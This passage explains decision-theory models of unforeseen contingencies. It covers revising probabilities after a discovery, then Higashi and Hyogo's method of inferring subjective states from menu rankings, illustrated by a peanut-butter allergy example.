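Keeping the old ratios is also questionable when the discovery bears on the old possibilities. If the rash shows that treatment A works differently than the doctor thought, she may want to reconsider how likely A is to cure the patient. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. The urn experiment by Becker and colleagues doesn't settle how people respond to such discoveries, because the new prize had no obvious bearing on the old ones.

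### Inferring the states from choices

So far, the analyst has specified the states or built them from acts and consequences. In *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space*, Higashi and Hyogo (2008) instead infer the states from how a person ranks menus that she will choose from later. If she wants to keep an option that she wouldn't choose today, she must have in mind some future in which she would choose it.

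In their example, a woman who used to love peanut butter has developed an allergy to it. She can have a menu with only an orange that is sweet with probability 0.9, or a menu with the same orange and some bread with peanut butter. She prefers the second menu, which shows that she considers it possible that the allergy will disappear. But she would give up the bread and peanut butter for any increase in the probability that the orange is sweet, even to 0.901. So the end of her allergy matters only as a tie-breaker, and belongs on her second level.

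Higashi and Hyogo prove that a few axioms on a person's ranking of menus are equivalent to a lexicographic representation. Each "state" is a possible future taste, and a list of weights ranks the tastes level by level. Her choices determine which tastes first appear at each level of the shortest such list, but not the weights. If we double the utilities for one taste and halve its weight at every level, she ranks all menus as before, so we can't read the weights as probabilities.

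This method lets an analyst discover contingencies the analyst hadn't thought of, as long as the person choosing has thought of them. If she has never considered that she might develop an allergy to oranges, she has no reason to pay for a menu with an alternative to them, so the analyst can't infer that possibility from her choices.
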